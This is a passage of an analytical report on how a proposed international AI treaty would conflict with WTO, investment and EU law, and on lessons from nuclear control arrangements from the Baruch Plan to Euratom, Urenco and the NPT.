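| Meaning | What happens to the older duty | Does it work against a state outside the consortium? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later treaty prevails in law | It gives way between states that joined both treaties | No | The 1994 agreement on deep-seabed mining |
| A state lawfully leaves the older treaty | It ends after a notice period | Yes, but the departing state loses its own rights too | The United States leaving a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 |
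| A state knowingly breaks the older treaty | It continues, and the state must put up with the consequences | In practice, but not in law | The European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef |

In 1998 the EU lost a WTO case over its beef ban and kept the ban anyway. The next year the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra duties on $116.8 million of European goods a year, which the EU could easily afford. Breaking a treaty can therefore be a workable policy for a rich government, but it does not change the law.

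### When the later treaty prevails

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides most of the rules. Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject. If every party to the old treaty has joined the new one, the old one applies only where the two are compatible. If some parties to the old treaty have not joined the new one, the new treaty prevails between states that joined both, while the old one still governs between a state that joined both and a state that joined only the old one.

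Suppose Japan and South Korea join the consortium but Brazil does not. All three belong to the WTO. Japan and South Korea can let the AI treaty govern their chip trade with each other. Japan's trade with Brazil stays under WTO rules, and Japan cannot use the AI treaty as a defence against Brazil because Brazil never agreed to it.

Even between Japan and South Korea, the newer treaty might not automatically override the older one. Article 30 applies only if the two treaties have the same subject matter, and a trade lawyer could argue that AI safety and trade are different subjects. The International Law Commission is the group of UN legal experts who prepared the Vienna Convention. According to *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a commentary on a trade-law blog, the Commission thought this same-subject test led to absurd results, while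 some WTO rulings had defined a conflict between treaties more narrowly.

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) concludes that the rule that a later treaty overrides an earlier one is strongest among treaties that share institutions or goals. When treaties belong to different fields, such as trade and security, the later one does not necessarily prevail, and states should try to comply with both. A state that cannot do so risks being held responsible for breaching one of them, and no general rule determines which one it should breach. Members of a consortium should therefore state in writing which treaty prevails instead of relying on the date.

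Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves. If the treaty does not provide for such changes, they must not affect the other parties' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose, and the other parties are entitled to notice. Under this article, Japan and South Korea could agree to inspect each other's chip shipments, but not to stop selling chips to Brazil. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, ruled in 2015 that the organisation's own procedures for amendments and waivers take priority over Article 41. A WTO panel might therefore disregard even a deal that affected only consortium members.

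### Void treaties and treaties that end

Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The Commission's list of examples includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Article 64 applies the same rule to existing treaties when a new peremptory norm emerges. A ban on superintelligence could therefore void every treaty that conflicted with it, but only if the international community of states as a whole accepted that the ban allowed no exceptions. The United States will not yet accept even ordinary international rules on AI.

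Article 59 ends an old treaty when all of its parties conclude a new one on the same subject and either intend the new one to replace it or cannot apply both. A consortium of nine states, or even a hundred, could not use this article to replace the WTO agreement, which had 166 members at the end of 2024.

Article 60, the remedy for a serious breach, applies only to a breach of the older treaty itself. Training a forbidden model does not break any WTO rule, so a government's trading partners cannot use the training run as a reason to stop following WTO rules in their dealings with it.

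Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, looks more promising for governments that fear superintelligence. It lets a state leave a treaty after an unforeseen change if the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Japan could argue that in 1994 nobody imagined that a duty to sell computer chips might help a foreign laboratory endanger everyone. Brazil could reply that selling chips involves the same work as before, and that the prospect of new technology is why countries trade in it.

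Courts have been strict about such claims. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered whether Hungary could abandon a 1977 agreement to build dams on the Danube. Hungary cited political change, the project's falling economic value and new environmental knowledge, but the court found that none of this had transformed the remaining obligations radically enough. Hungary also pleaded necessity, which excuses a breach when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The court rejected that too, because the environmental dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them. A government that broke a trade treaty over a possible future superintelligence would face the same objections. Even if the plea succeeded, necessity would excuse the breach only while the danger lasted.

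Article 62 could matter more for leaving the AI treaty itself. Finke thinks it would most likely apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke's paper or any of the published drafts would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one. A withdrawal clause would protect members much better.

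### The one treaty with priority

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other international agreement. According to the International Law Commission, this also applies to obligations under binding Security Council decisions.

The Court applied this rule in 1992. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya relied on a 1971 convention on aviation crimes, which allowed it to try the suspects itself. The Security Council then ordered Libya to comply with the demand. The Court declined to protect Libya's rights under the convention because, on a preliminary view, the Council's order prevailed.

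An AI treaty could copy the wording of Article 103 of the UN Charter, which gives the Charter priority over other treaties, but it would not have the same effect. The Charter has priority because almost every state has accepted it, and Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an explicit exception for it. A similar clause in a consortium's treaty would bind only the consortium's members in their dealings with one another.

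### A sample conflict clause

Neither version of MIRI's draft treaty has an article on conflicts with older trade or investment treaties. The Commission recommends that such a clause be as clear and specific as possible, name the provisions it affects and, where appropriate, be linked to a way of settling disputes. It also warns that a conflict clause may not affect the rights of third parties. A clause on these lines might read:

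1. Between Parties, the articles of this Treaty on training limits, chip transfers and inspections prevail over any conflicting obligation in the agreements listed in Annex A.
2. A Party shall not use the dispute procedure of a listed agreement to challenge a measure that another Party needs to take under those articles. The tribunal established by this Treaty shall hear the dispute.
3. Nothing in this Treaty affects the rights of a State that is not a Party, or any obligation under the Charter of the United Nations.
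4. Within six months of joining, each Party shall declare any agreement with a non-Party that prevents it from carrying out this Treaty. It shall then try to renegotiate that agreement and, if this fails, withdraw from it as its terms allow.
5. From the date of signature, no Party shall make an agreement or approve a contract in order to evade this Treaty.

Annex A would list the WTO agreement and the members' investment treaties. The table shows how far each paragraph would reach.

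| Paragraph | Effect between members | Effect on a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Priority | The AI treaty prevails on the named subjects | None |
| 2. Disputes | A member that goes to the WTO anyway breaks the AI treaty | None; it can still bring a WTO case |
| 3. Rights of others | Members cannot use the treaty to justify an act the Charter forbids | Confirms rights it already has |
| 4. Old agreements | Members must renegotiate or leave | It may refuse new terms, but cannot stop a lawful withdrawal |
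| 5. Evasion | Members must block deals made to beat the deadline | It keeps its rights under any deal already made |

The second paragraph offers less protection than it appears to. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States over soft drinks, the Appellate Body took the view that a WTO panel could not decline a case properly within its jurisdiction. If South Korea took Japan to the WTO despite promising not to, the panel would probably hear the case, and Japan would have to seek a remedy under the AI treaty.

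The consortium would gain nothing by deleting the third paragraph, because outsiders would have the same rights without it. Stating those rights would reassure governments that are deciding whether to join, and would warn members not to expect the treaty to protect them in a case brought by an outsider.

Members could also put the priority rule in the older treaty. When Canada, Mexico and the United States signed their free trade agreement in 1992, they agreed that certain trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol and in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste would prevail over the agreement. A consortium could ask its trading partners to add an AI treaty to a similar list. Each partner would have to agree to accept a restriction on trade, but would not have to limit its own AI.

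### Can a member bar AI trade with an outsider?

Suppose Japan stops selling AI chips to Brazil and bars Brazilian AI services because Brazil has not joined the AI treaty. The WTO agreement governs trade between the two countries. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, prohibits members from banning imports from or exports to each other. The parallel treaty on services prohibits members from treating one member's suppliers worse than another's. Japan would therefore need an exception to justify these measures.

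The obvious exception to try is the security exception in GATT Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in three situations. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials on trade law, lists them. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". AI chips are not nuclear materials, and Japan could use the military supply rule for chips sold to the Brazilian army but not for chips sold to a university. Japan would therefore have to show that there was an emergency.

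The leading ruling on emergencies came from a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From 2014 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other countries, and from 2016 it forced much of the traffic through Belarus. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. Russia replied that the matter concerned its security and argued, with United States support, that a panel had no power to review such a claim. In *Russia* (2019), the WTO panel rejected that argument but found that Russia had met the conditions of the GATT security exception. According to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, this was the first WTO ruling to discuss that exception, and it was unusual for a panel to find no violation at all.

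The panel divided the decisions between itself and the state that invokes the exception:

| Question | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a war or an emergency in international relations? | The panel | Objective fact |
| Did the state act during that emergency? | The panel | Objective fact |
| Which of its security interests are at stake? | The state | Good faith, with enough explanation to show that the interests are genuine |
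| Do the measures have a believable connection to those interests? | The panel | They must not be implausible as protection |
| Are the measures necessary? | The state | Its own judgement |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes, even serious ones, do not count unless they affect defence or public order. Russia's situation easily qualified because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. Because the situation was so close to war, it accepted a very sketchy explanation of Russia's security interests, but it would expect more detail from a state whose emergency was further from armed conflict.

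Japan's case would depend on what Brazil was doing. If Brazil had no frontier laboratory and had merely declined to join, its relations with Japan would be normal, and Japan would almost certainly lose. If Brazil were secretly assembling 100,000 chips to break the training limit, Japan could argue that a heightened crisis existed. The negotiating history would help Japan a little, because the United States proposed the wording on emergencies with 1939 to 1941 in mind, when it was not yet at war but had already restricted trade to protect itself. An emergency can therefore begin before an attack. But Japan would still have to persuade a panel of trade specialists to accept its view that the danger from superintelligence was real.

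A consortium that writes a trade ban into its treaty would also face a timing problem. The exception covers action "taken in time of" an emergency, but a standing ban would apply to every outsider from the first day, even without an emergency. Members would have a better defence if the treaty let them restrict trade with a particular state after inspectors or intelligence agencies had found evidence against it.

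The coalition's motives would matter too. The WTO panel's example of bad faith was a state that relabelled its ordinary trade interests as security interests. MIRI's researchers propose banning outsiders' AI services partly to protect the coalition's companies, and Brazil's lawyers would cite that as evidence of protectionism.

Later panels have been harder on states that were not close to war. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a global glut of steel was not an emergency. Another panel rejected it for rules on labelling goods from Hong Kong, accepting that relations were tense but not that they had broken down enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings have no legal effect. Japan could not easily block a ruling in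 Brazil's favour this way, because both countries have accepted a substitute appeal procedure.

GATT Article XX offers another defence, for measures necessary to protect human life or health. It does not require an emergency, but the state must show that no milder measure would work and must not discriminate unfairly between countries where the same conditions prevail. Forethought's plan lets outsiders that verifiably keep to the training limit go on trading in AI products, so members could argue that they treat similar countries the same way. They would still have trouble defending the ban on selling frontier chips to those outsiders. The MIRI draft would be much harder to defend because it would deny chips to almost all outsiders, however safe.

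### A waiver or a Security Council order

Japan could instead ask the WTO for a waiver. In exceptional circumstances, members may waive any obligation if three-quarters of them (125 of 166) vote in favour, though in practice they look for consensus. The waiver must have an end date, and members review it every year if it lasts longer than a year.

The diamond trade offers a close precedent. Under the Kimberley Process, states certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebel armies, and participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver to protect this ban, and the WTO granted it in 2003 and has renewed it several times. Diamonds were an easy case because the trade was small, the harm was already visible and any government could join by setting up a certification system. An AI waiver would ask outsiders to vote for their own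 exclusion from a technology they badly want, so it would probably pass only if it did not exclude states in good standing.

A Security Council resolution would be the strongest defence. If the Council ordered all states to stop supplying AI chips to Brazil, Article 103 of the UN Charter would put that order above Japan's WTO obligations. The GATT also has an exception for action members take to carry out their Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. A resolution that only recommended a ban would not be enough, because it would give Japan no Charter obligation that could prevail over its WTO obligations.

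Even if the Security Council issued a binding order, courts could still review how it was carried out. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled a European regulation that froze a man's assets under Security Council sanctions, because he had not been given a fair chance to defend himself. The Council's order still bound EU countries under international law, but the EU had to change how it carried the order out. An AI company on a sanctions list could bring a similar case in a member's courts.

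Finally, Japan could break the rule. Ukraine's case took two years and seven months from complaint to report, and WTO rulings normally do not award damages for past losses. If Japan lost, Brazil could ask to raise tariffs on Japanese goods in proportion to the trade Brazil was losing. Those tariffs would cost Japan little if the ban covered only a few thousand chips. If AI became part of most goods and services, the permitted retaliation could become very large, and dozens of excluded countries might claim it at once. Japan could also leave the WTO on six months' notice, but it would lose its WTO trading rights with every other member.

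### Protective actions and the ban on force

The ban on force is much stricter than trade rules, which have exceptions and modest penalties. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state. The accepted exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary.

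Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike.

MIRI's researchers want low training limits because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. That same uncertainty would make it hard for a state that bombed a data centre to show that the training run there was about to cause a catastrophe. The best reply is that it may be too late to act once a superintelligence exists, so the threat should count as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives. Some lawyers take that view of nuclear weapons. But a government could make the same argument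 about any rival's laboratory, and it would be the one deciding whether the argument was sound.

The MIRI draft's promise not to treat protective actions as aggression would have some force between members, because they would have consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly gives the organisation a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly of leaders decides whether to intervene, while a single member could act under the MIRI draft. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years earlier counts if the government objects at the time of the intervention.

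A non-member would not have consented to the treaty, so if members unlawfully bombed its data centre, it would have a right of self-defence regardless of what the members had agreed among themselves.

The drafting of Article XII creates a larger risk. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void as a whole. If a court decided that Article XII authorised aggression, the chip registers, inspections and training limits would also be void. That outcome is unlikely, because courts try to read treaties as compatible with such norms and could interpret Article XII as allowing only lawful force. But under that reading, the article would add very little to the rights states already have.

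The earlier version of the draft, from If Anyone Builds It, contains a partial solution. It anticipates that different treaties would cover different subjects in practice. If protective actions had their own treaty, a ruling against that treaty would leave the limits on AI in place. Members could also restrict the article to measures short of force, such as sanctions and seizing chips on their own territory, and leave military action to the Security Council.

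### Investors and the European Union

A consortium that closed or absorbed private laboratories would face claims from foreign shareholders. Investment treaties protect companies and people from one country who invest in another, and many let them sue the host government before an international tribunal. According to *Missing Masters* (2022), virtually every country has at least one investment treaty, and more than 300 free trade agreements with investment chapters are also in force.

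If the United States joined a ban and shut down an American laboratory in which a Singaporean fund owned shares, the fund could bring a claim under the trade agreement between the two countries that took effect in 2004. Such agreements generally let a government take property for a public purpose if it pays compensation, so they would make the ban expensive but not illegal. The government might not have to pay, however, because tribunals often accept that fair, general rules made to protect the public are not expropriation, and the agreement lets each government judge what its own security requires. Nationalising a laboratory and continuing its work would be harder to defend than closing every laboratory above the same limit.

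Members could cancel their investment treaties with one another, although many of these treaties protect existing investments for ten years or more after they end. Twenty-three EU states agreed in 2020 to end their investment treaties with one another and to cancel those protections too. They could do so because every state involved consented. Singapore, as an outsider, would not have to give up its investors' rights.

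EU members face a further difficulty because they do not control their own trade policy. Forethought's plan includes Germany and the Netherlands as founders, but neither may sign a treaty that bars AI trade with outsiders unless the EU authorises it or also joins. Member states also may not make treaties that would affect common EU rules, and the EU already has such rules on AI. They do remain responsible for national security, and the Dutch government has used national licences to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Because the boundary between EU and national powers is uncertain, the EU and all 27 members would probably have to sign, which can be slow. Nine years after the EU signed its 2016 trade agreement with Canada, some national parliaments had still not approved it.

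If Germany signed alone and the EU's court objected, Germany would probably still be bound to its treaty partners. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty by citing its own rules on who may conclude treaties only if the rule was fundamental and the violation was obvious. In 2002 the EU's court ruled against several member states over their aviation agreements with the United States, but the agreements stayed in force until the governments replaced them.

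### How earlier treaties dealt with prior agreements

The founders of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, faced much the same problem in 1957. Some of them already had nuclear agreements with outside countries, and the new treaty gave the community wide powers over nuclear fuel. Article 105 of the Euratom treaty protected agreements and contracts made with outsiders before 1958 if the members or companies involved reported them to the European Commission within 30 days. However, a state could not rely on a deal made in the nine months between the treaty's signature and its entry into force if the Court of Justice found that evading the treaty had been a decisive reason for making it.

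Under Article 106, members with older nuclear cooperation agreements had to join the Commission in negotiating with the outside countries so that the community could take over the agreements' rights and duties as far as possible. Those countries kept their rights unless they agreed to a change. An AI consortium would need the rule against evasion even more, because companies could order years' worth of chips for customers in non-member countries after the treaty was signed but before it took effect.

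Euratom then had to fit in with a later and larger treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Euratom already inspected its members and did not want a rival system to replace its own. Five of its members signed the new treaty but did not ratify it until the two organisations had agreed on inspections. In 1973 they agreed that Euratom would continue its inspections and that the IAEA would verify the results, with the right to make its own measurements. The five ratified in 1975. The agreement avoided the question of which treaty prevailed by making the two inspection systems compatible, an approach the International Law Commission also recommends. However, it took effect only in 1977, almost nine years after governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

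The revision of the deep-seabed rules came closer to a real override. The UN's 1982 convention on the law of the sea put minerals on the ocean floor under an international authority. The convention limited production and required mining companies to share their technology, and the United States and most other industrial countries refused to join. Governments changed these rules in a separate agreement in July 1994, months before the convention took effect. The new agreement prevails wherever the two conflict, and since then any state that ratifies the convention also accepts the changes.

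The drafters gave governments that had already ratified the original convention a simplified way to accept the new agreement. If they signed it, their silence afterward counted as consent. A few never formally accepted it but have followed it in practice. The override worked because hardly anyone wanted to defend the old rules, which would have had little value without the mining companies' home countries. An AI consortium could use the same method to rewrite its own terms for a late but essential member such as China. The method would not help override a trade system that outsiders value. It also does not guarantee that an essential member will join. The United States, for example, signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it.

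Governments replaced the original GATT of 1947 by leaving it. The WTO agreement took over its rules, as *Article XV* of the earlier MIRI draft notes, but it is legally a separate treaty that states had to join. Countries had to accept its rules on goods, services and patents as a single package. The United States and the European Community joined the WTO and then withdrew from the old agreement, so any country that refused the package would have lost its rights in the world's two largest markets. Almost every country joined, and no country broke a treaty by switching.

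This is the most effective and most coercive precedent for a consortium. If the United States, China and the EU all left the WTO and founded a new trade body whose members had to accept AI limits, few countries could realistically stay out. Nine founders without China could not exert the same pressure, since the rest of the world could keep trading under the existing rules.

### Does the danger justify breaking treaties?

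MIRI's researchers come closest to arguing that an AI treaty can override older ones. They hold that no state may build superintelligence, even if it has signed no treaty, and their earlier draft compares a non-member's creation of superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. They add that states will protect themselves regardless of precedent, and that setting out the conditions for protective actions in advance makes misuse less likely. The second point has some merit, because a published list of targets and stopping conditions would give other governments a standard to hold an attacker to.

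People writing about trade and treaties in general give the opposite warning. The WTO panel thought the trading system would lose its security and predictability if states could escape their obligations simply by declaring a security interest. American officials argued over the same issue in 1947. Some wanted their government to be the sole judge of its own security, while others thought other countries would abuse such a right and make the charter worthless. The second group's concern partly prevailed.

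MIRI's researchers list the downsides of their plan, including lost benefits from AI and the end of the American lead, but do not mention damage to other treaties. The panel and the Commission were not thinking about AI.

If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%, some damage to trade law is acceptable, but that damage would also weaken the AI treaty. Finke assumes that, without switches to disable each other's chips, great powers would keep an AI agreement mainly because breaking it would harm their reputation. A government that broke its trade commitments because it judged the cause important enough would give its partners reason to suspect that it would later break its commitments to them too.

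## What do nuclear agreements show?

Belfield and MIRI's researchers both use nuclear agreements as models, because governments have spent eighty years trying to control a technology with both civilian and military uses. In 1946 the United States proposed that one international body own or run all dangerous nuclear work, which is the closest precedent for giving a single consortium the sole right to build powerful AI.

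### One owner for all dangerous work

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping nuclear energy peaceful. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, expected the Commission to look to Washington for a plan, and his committee asked five consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

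The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors, produce medical isotopes and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants rejected a simpler scheme, in which governments would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, because they thought it would fail as long as rival governments ran their own mines and reactors. Their plan needed every state with uranium or a large industry to take part, above all the Soviet Union.

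The consultants' main argument was that violations would be easier to detect if only the Authority could mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation, whereas if governments could mine for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine's uranium was for. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants thought this would make large-scale inspection unnecessary except for raw materials.

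The same argument partly supports an exclusive AI laboratory. If MAGIC had the sole right to train models above 10^24 FLOP, an inspector who found such a run elsewhere would not need to know the model's purpose. But the inspector would still have to establish that the chips were training a model rather than answering customers' questions, because ordinary data centres would remain legal. To get the full benefit, a consortium would have to own every large data centre. Even MIRI's draft only requires owners to keep their chips in monitored buildings.

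The consultants also wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if an activity thought to be safe was dangerous. Its plants would be spread across several countries, so that no government would inherit all of them if the Authority collapsed. MacAskill proposes putting half of the data centres outside the United States for the same reason.

The consultants expected the Authority to lease out "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that such fuel is not possible, although people believed it was at the time. The Authority might therefore have spread bomb material around the world while believing it was harmless. A consortium that shared model weights after training the model to refuse dangerous requests would run a similar risk, because researchers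 have repeatedly removed such safeguards from models with public weights.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he made punishment central. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and he wanted to stop the great powers from using their Security Council vetoes to protect them. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later.

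| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international Authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
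| Role of the Security Council | No veto on atomic matters | Oversees the treaty, with the veto intact |

The Soviet government objected to the order of the steps as well as to the loss of its veto. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the Soviets had a point. He said their only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned those secrets and then abandoned the plan.

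A register of AI chips could raise the same problem. Researchers know less about China's chips than about American ones, so China might reveal more by declaring its clusters. The MIRI draft reduces the problem by giving every member the same deadline.

Negotiating would also have given away secrets. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other governments needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

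The Soviet position softened late in 1946. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control and inspection, and Gromyko accepted that inspectors could decide routine matters by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left. On 30 December the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it never took effect.

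The vote helps explain the Soviet attitude. If Moscow could count on only one of the other 11 members, it would have lost almost every dispute under majority rule. China would be in the same position if it joined a consortium founded by nine American allies.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. The veto also mattered little in practice, because the only serious punishment for a great power would have been war.

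Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal threat to Stalin. Many American officials regarded the bomb as their best defence against the larger Soviet army. They also expected their monopoly to last, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. In 1944 the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

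This is one case, and most of the evidence comes from the American side, so it cannot prove that a single exclusive developer is unworkable. Some of the causes of failure are also weaker today. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, which made a fair exchange hard to design. The United States and China both have frontier AI developers now, so the two governments could give up the same thing at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list a similar balance of power among the changes that might have made agreement possible in 1946.

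Other causes remain. American leaders may again overestimate how long their lead will last, and inspections that satisfied Washington might still be unacceptable to Beijing. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (June 2026), a blog essay about superintelligence, concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The later nuclear agreements were all partial in this sense.

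### Euratom's ownership on paper

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Euratom in 1957 to develop nuclear energy together. France already had a substantial nuclear programme, and West Germany and Belgium also had firm views. Yet according to the European Parliament's working paper *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002), Euratom's promoters thought nuclear energy was so new that no country would have interests to defend. The six argued over whether Euratom should own all nuclear materials, whether it should build its own enrichment plant and whether members could make weapons. The paper attributes "a weak treaty" to these unresolved differences.

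The treaty still gave Euratom extensive powers on paper. Under *Chapter 6 Supplies*, a Supply Agency has first call on the ores and nuclear fuel that members produce, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. Article 86 makes the Community the owner of all "special fissile materials", mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, as soon as anyone in a member state produces or imports them.

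Practice was much looser. Whoever holds the material may use it freely within the treaty's rules, and *Euratom* (Vassanelli, 1969) cites a legal scholar's view that the Community's ownership had none of the legal features of ordinary ownership. Under rules adopted in 1960, users negotiated their own contracts, which counted as approved if the Agency did not respond within eight days. France made some contracts without the Agency. It argued that the supply rules had lapsed because the member governments had not confirmed them after seven years, but the European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971.

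The modern system is similar. Under the *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021), a supply contract is void unless the Euratom Supply Agency signs it. But power companies choose their own suppliers and negotiate freely, and the Agency normally has ten working days to decide. It can take over fuel distribution only if regular supplies are in danger.

The Agency can, however, set conditions for signing a contract. In the case behind the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994), the German power company KLE wanted to buy 400 tonnes of uranium. The Agency would sign only on conditions, and the Commission sided with the Agency.

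Euratom's inspection powers are stronger than its ownership rights. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, operators must report the nuclear material they hold. Inspectors may go anywhere in the European Union and question anyone who works with the material, and the Commission can take it away from a company that breaks the rules. But inspectors cannot inspect material that a government has set aside for defence. France tested its first bomb in 1960 without leaving Euratom or breaking its treaty.

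An AI treaty could easily create the same kind of ownership. If it declared that the consortium owned every large model but left the weights on the companies' computers, the companies would still control the models. A military exemption like Euratom's would be worse, because a government could move a forbidden training run to a defence laboratory.

The signature rule would be more useful. If AI chip sales were valid only once the consortium's agency had signed the contract, the agency would know every lawful buyer, and companies could still negotiate their own prices. A government could cheat by ignoring the rule, but ordinary companies would have a strong reason to comply because they could not enforce an unsigned contract in court.

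### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to enrich uranium together using gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the lighter atoms, uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. The work is dangerous because the same machines can produce fuel for power stations, which usually need uranium containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, and material for bombs, which need about 90%. The countries' joint company, Urenco, has become one of the world's largest enrichers.

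A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises Urenco's security, safeguards and transfers of technology. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any of them can block a deal. In the late 1970s, Dutch demands for stricter controls delayed a contract to supply Brazil. Inspectors from Euratom and the IAEA check that nobody diverts uranium from the plants.

The worst failure was a leak of information rather than uranium. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo site helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers, and soon took charge of an enrichment programme there.

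Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network had already begun selling centrifuge technology abroad, and its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

The Joint Committee's voting rules could not have prevented this theft. The three governments had guarded against one another and against the misuse of their uranium, but the thief was a subcontractor's employee from a country outside the agreement. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would face the same danger, since private companies would do the work under contract and would presumably hire subcontractors. A rule limiting the most sensitive material to vetted staff has to cover translators and technicians as well as scientists.

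In 2005 the three governments let the French company Areva buy half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business. Areva could run the centrifuges in its own plant, but only as sealed "black boxes" whose design it could not see. An AI consortium could similarly let members use a model over a network without giving them its weights. Members would then depend on whoever ran the computers, so the arrangement would suit late joiners better than founders that wanted protection from the United States.

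### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has far more members than Euratom or Urenco but pools much less. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may develop peaceful nuclear energy with other members' help, and those five states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

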